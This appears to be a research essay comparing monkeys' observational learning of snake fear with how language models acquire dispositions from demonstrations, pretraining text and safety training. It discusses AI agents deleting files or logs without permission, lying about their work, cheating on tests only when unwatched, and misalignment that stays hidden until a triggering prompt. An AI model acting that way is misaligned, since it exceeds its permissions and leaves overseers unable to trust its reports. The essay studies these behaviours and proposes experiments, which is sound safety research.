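Say one disposition starts at 0.1% and another at 10%, and each demonstration triples the odds of either.

| Demonstrations | Starts at 0.1% | Starts at 10% |
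|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 50% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 90% |
| 8 | 86.8% | 99.9% |

Four demonstrations multiply the odds by 3⁴, or 81. This raises the probability of the rarer disposition from 0.1% to about 7.5% (odds of 1/999 to 81/999) and that of the more common one from 10% to 90% (odds of 1/9 to 81/9). Every demonstration had the same effect on the odds of both, but someone who saw only the results after four demonstrations might conclude that observers resist the rarer disposition. It needs only four or five more demonstrations to reach about 90% too.

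A model could also be selective because demonstrations carry more weight for one disposition than for another. If two dispositions both start at a probability of 1%, and each demonstration triples the odds of one but multiplies the odds of the other by only 1.2, four demonstrations bring them to 45% and 2%. A researcher can distinguish unequal weights from unequal starting probabilities by plotting the logarithm of each disposition's odds against the number of demonstrations. The two lines are parallel if only the starting probabilities differ, and have different slopes if the weights differ.

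Real models probably gain less from each additional example. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes how models take on a persona from examples in their context. It also adds a starting term and an evidence term to get the log odds, but its evidence term grows more slowly than the number of examples. If four demonstrations counted for as much as two, the dispositions in the table would reach 0.9% and 50%. The lines would bend but stay the same distance apart.

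How often a model already names an animal helps explain some differences in how strongly it picks up a preference for that animal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained copies of GPT-4.1 nano on unrelated text paraphrased by a teacher with a favourite animal. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins in 53.1% of answers, compared with 34.0% for students of a neutral teacher. For wolves, the figures were 5.5% and 3.4%. The gain for dolphins was nine times larger in percentage points, but the odds rose by similar factors, about 2.2 for dolphins and 1.7 for wolves. Starting points do not explain every difference, since owls started at 13.4%, well above wolves, but their odds rose only about 1.3-fold, which was not statistically significant.

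If a model learns a behavior but something keeps it from acting on what it learned, another kind of test is needed. Cook and Mineka mention Albert Bandura's experiments from the 1960s, in which children watched a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. When children had an attractive incentive to imitate the adult, they did so even if the film had shown the adult being punished. Seeing the punishment had therefore discouraged them from imitating the adult without preventing them from learning the behavior. A similar incentive might show whether the Claude agents, which reported a teammate's cheating but never cheated themselves, had acquired any tendency to cheat.

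### Equal behaviour before training

Cook and Mineka's two groups behaved alike before training, which rules out an obvious existing fear of snakes. The monkeys could still have had a hidden readiness to treat snakes as dangerous, because a monkey may reach for food without hesitation until its sense of danger passes some threshold. If snakes start closer to that threshold than flowers do, the same frightened demonstrator could be enough to make a monkey fear snakes but not flowers.

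Preparedness could itself work through an unequal hidden starting point. The monkeys' result would still be real, but they would not have needed a special rule for learning about snakes.

Small samples can hide unequal starting points in agents too. If an agent deletes files without permission in 1% of runs and lies about its work in 0.1%, a test of 60 such agents has a 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, chance of showing no deletions and a 94% chance of showing no lies. About half of such tests would therefore show neither behaviour. After four demonstrations that each tripled the odds, deletion would rise to 45% and lying to only 7.5%.

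With an open model, researchers can often calculate the probability of a rare answer directly instead of waiting for one to appear. This is an advantage over working with monkeys, but the calculation gives the probability only for the prompts the researchers try.

A model may start out more likely to learn some behaviours than others for reasons unrelated to harm. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) treats a network's training as Bayesian updating that favours simple solutions. Each solution's starting probability is proportional to 2 to the power of −K^β, where K measures the solution's complexity and β is a constant. If β is 1, a solution that takes ten more bits to describe starts about a thousand times less likely. Always cheating on broken tests might therefore be easier to learn than cheating only when no auditor is watching, because the second behaviour needs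 an extra condition.

### What a genome can specify

Evolution could make snakes easier to learn about without building in a fear of them. The neuroscience researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Two subsystems* (2026), lists fear of snakes among the cases where tying an inborn sensory cue to a reaction is useful. But Byrnes argues that the genome can't use the visual cortex to recognise the snake, because the cortex learns from experience and the genome can't specify in advance which of its neurons will come to represent snakes. Byrnes instead places the detector in the brainstem, which processes vision separately and doesn't have to learn how from scratch.

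*Neuroscience of human social instincts*, also by Byrnes, explains how such a detector could guide learning. The detector responds to simple patterns of shape and movement, so it makes mistakes. When it fires, it turns the animal's attention to whatever set it off, and the animal learns faster while it is paying attention. So someone who is daydreaming about a singer when a spider appears learns to react to spiders, not to the singer.

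This is a hypothesis about brains in general, and the monkey experiments limit how it could apply to snakes. The toy snakes on the tapes did not move, so a detector that required slithering would not have responded to them, though one for long, low shapes might have.

Cecilia Heyes, Nick Chater and Dominic Dwyer take a similar view of attention in a 2020 paper quoted in the blog post *Attention to snakes not fear of snakes* (2020), arguing that evolution has mostly changed the systems that bring information in, not the central machinery of learning. Infants aged six to nine months, for instance, show a larger drop in heart rate when watching snakes than when watching elephants, which suggests closer attention but not fear. In the worked example, each demonstration involving snakes would then carry more weight. The food task results suggest that any such advantage would be limited to frightening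 situations.

A genome would find it much harder to build a detector for dishonesty than one for snakes. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* doesn't discuss snakes, but it makes a similar contrast. Turner argues that a genome could wire a face detector to the eyes but could not build a detector that fires when a person thinks about cheating on a partner, because the brain learns that concept during life, in a place the genome can't predict. Turner puts the chance that the genome can access several such mental events at about 3%.

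Language models don't face this obstacle, because their training text can describe cheating. A model could therefore be selective about deception as a category, however it looks, while a monkey's bias has to start from something visible. Such selectivity works only if the model recognises that a case belongs to the category, and the agents that accepted a request to delete files may not have done so.

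### What models read about AI

A language model starts with random weights and no evolutionary history. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train it on an enormous body of general text that includes novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, and varied only the material about AI.

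The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the pretraining documents. For two more models, they added artificial documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faced a difficult choice. The AI chose the misaligned action in one set of documents and the aligned action in the other. Each set made up about 1% of the text.

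The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The researchers had written documents to match about two-thirds of the questions and held back the rest to test whether any effect would carry over to them.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
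|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

At first sight, models seem to learn more readily from good examples than from bad ones. On the questions with matching documents, the aligned examples cut the odds of a misaligned choice to about an eighth, while the misaligned examples raised them by only about a quarter. The two sets were nearly equal in size, and a ceiling or floor effect can't easily explain the difference because the ordinary model started close to 50%.

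A simpler explanation is that ordinary text already contains many examples of misaligned AIs, so a few more may add little, just as later examples add less in the Bayesian model. Researchers could test this by adding the misaligned documents to the filtered text and checking whether they have a larger effect there. The documents may also have differed in writing quality. Other language models wrote them, and safety training may have made those models better at writing about good conduct.

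The effects partly survived further training in conversation and safety. With a prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model that had read extra misaligned examples also chose it less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be because a bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has learned it well. A behaviour that is likely before this further training is therefore not always likely after it.

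### Personas that were there already

Pretraining text describes many kinds of character, and a model learns to continue text in the voice of any of them. This could explain emergent misalignment, since fine-tuning on a few bad acts may make the model more likely to play a bad character it already knew. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) states this view in its title. On this account, a disposition spreads easily when it belongs to a familiar character that a few examples can call up.

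All four of Tice and colleagues' kinds of pretraining, including the one that produced the fewest misaligned choices, still led to emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning. If the bad character came from stories about AI, models trained on fewer of them should have been harder to misalign. The character may instead come from text about people, since the filter kept text about human liars and criminals. Or the questions may have measured how the model behaves by default, but not how easily that behavior could change.

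Models also differ in how susceptible they are. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a 2026 replication by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found consistent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, mainly at the largest sizes. If a hidden persona is responsible, it is easier to bring out in some models than in others.

### Safety training

After pretraining, developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to behave honestly. This training could make a disposition less probable, make the model discount demonstrations of it, or stop the model from acting on it. These three effects would be hard to tell apart in ordinary use.

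*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives evidence that training can keep a model from acting on part of what it has learned without removing it. The researchers fine-tuned already misaligned copies of GPT-4o on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest answers. Misalignment on the standard questions fell almost to zero. But when a system prompt about coding resembled the earlier harmful training, one of these models still gave a substantial share of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

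This finding shows that a clean result under one prompt is weak evidence that a model has learned nothing. It doesn't show that the Claude agents were hiding a tendency to cheat, because the model had acquired the bad disposition before the corrective training, whereas the agents in the peer experiments had their safety training first.

Natural selection shaped monkeys' tendencies over many generations by keeping whatever helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, whereas developers choose the conduct they want and can change a model's tendencies quickly. Tice and colleagues got much of the benefit of their aligned documents by adding about a tenth as many in only the last 1% of pretraining. After safety training, the model trained this way chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on such documents throughout pretraining. A bias added this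 easily may also be easier to remove than a monkey's readiness to fear snakes.

### An experiment to match the spliced tapes

An experiment on language models could follow Cook and Mineka's design closely. It would need five things:

1. One transcript with only the object swapped. An agent finishes a job, deletes the activity log, notes that this saved time and receives approval. In the other version, the word "deletes" becomes "sorts" and nothing else changes.
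2. The reversed pairing. Each observer also reads about both actions. For half of the observers, the demonstrator deletes the log and declines to sort it, and for the other half it does the opposite. If merely mentioning deletion makes observers delete more, both groups will do so.
3. Observers with no prior exposure to either action.
4. Proof that the observers can learn about the neutral content in another way, for instance by earning a reward for sorting the log.
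5. A delayed test.

Monkeys learned about the dangerous object, but a model with safety training might show the reverse and learn to sort but not to delete. Researchers would then have to show that the model can learn to delete the log for a reward, because otherwise its failure might only mean that it can't do the task. They would also need to test several pairs of actions, since the two actions in a single pair could differ in some irrelevant way.

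A model's stored weights don't change with time, so a three-month wait would not serve as a delayed test. For learning in context, the equivalent is to test the agent in a new conversation, with any notes it would normally keep. For learning in weights, the equivalent is to train the model on something unrelated before testing it.

The table shows how far some existing studies meet these conditions.

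| Study | Only the object swapped | Reversed pairing | Unexposed observers | Learnable for reward | Delayed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and Mineka | Yes | Yes | Yes | Flowers only | After 2–5 days |
| Ozer and colleagues | No, messages differed in several ways | No | No | No | No |
| Vaid | No, labels changed instead | No | No | No | Partly, new task or agent |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | No, separate messages | No | No | No | Partly, context wiped but files kept |
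| Tice and colleagues | Partly, same situations but new text | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, after more training |

No published study appears to have met all five conditions with language models. Tice and colleagues come closest, although they did not set out to repeat the monkey experiments. In their documents, an AI in similar situations chooses one action, and the text includes its reasons for avoiding the other. But the two sets of documents differed by much more than a single word, and the models only chose between written options.

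### Observers that have never seen a snake

Observers with no prior exposure are the hardest part of the monkey experiments to reproduce with language models. A laboratory can raise a healthy monkey that has never encountered a snake, but a language model learns to read from text that also describes lying, cheating and deleting evidence. Without that text, it may not understand the demonstration at all.

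Small models trained on filtered text are a partial answer. Tice and colleagues' filtered model was trained on very little text about AI, but plenty about human misconduct. It chose the misaligned action in 31% of the situations with matching documents, when random choices would have given 50%, so it already tended towards good conduct and was not a blank observer. This tendency may have come from text about people, or from the way the questions described the two actions.

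Another problem is the small number of observers. Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each kind of text, because each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced Nvidia chip. Asking that model thousands of questions measures its tendencies precisely, but it is still like raising one monkey in each condition. Smaller models would allow more runs, with different random starting weights, but they might be too weak to learn from a transcript. Even the 6.9-billion-weight models could not work as agents.

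Researchers could get around part of this by making up a verb for something an agent does to a file and inserting it into the pretraining text of many small models. The text would describe the action as harmful to people for half of the models and as harmless for the other half. All the models would later be given the same demonstration. If the two halves picked up the action at different rates, the difference would have to come from the pretraining text. Varying the number of demonstrations would show whether that text had changed the starting probability of the action or the weight given to each demonstration.

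Cook and Mineka suggested a similar comparison for monkeys. They wrote that if evolution was responsible for the bias, primate species that evolved where no snakes preyed on them might not have it. Researchers can repeat a small model's pretraining with one subject left out, a direct test that isn't possible for a species' evolution.
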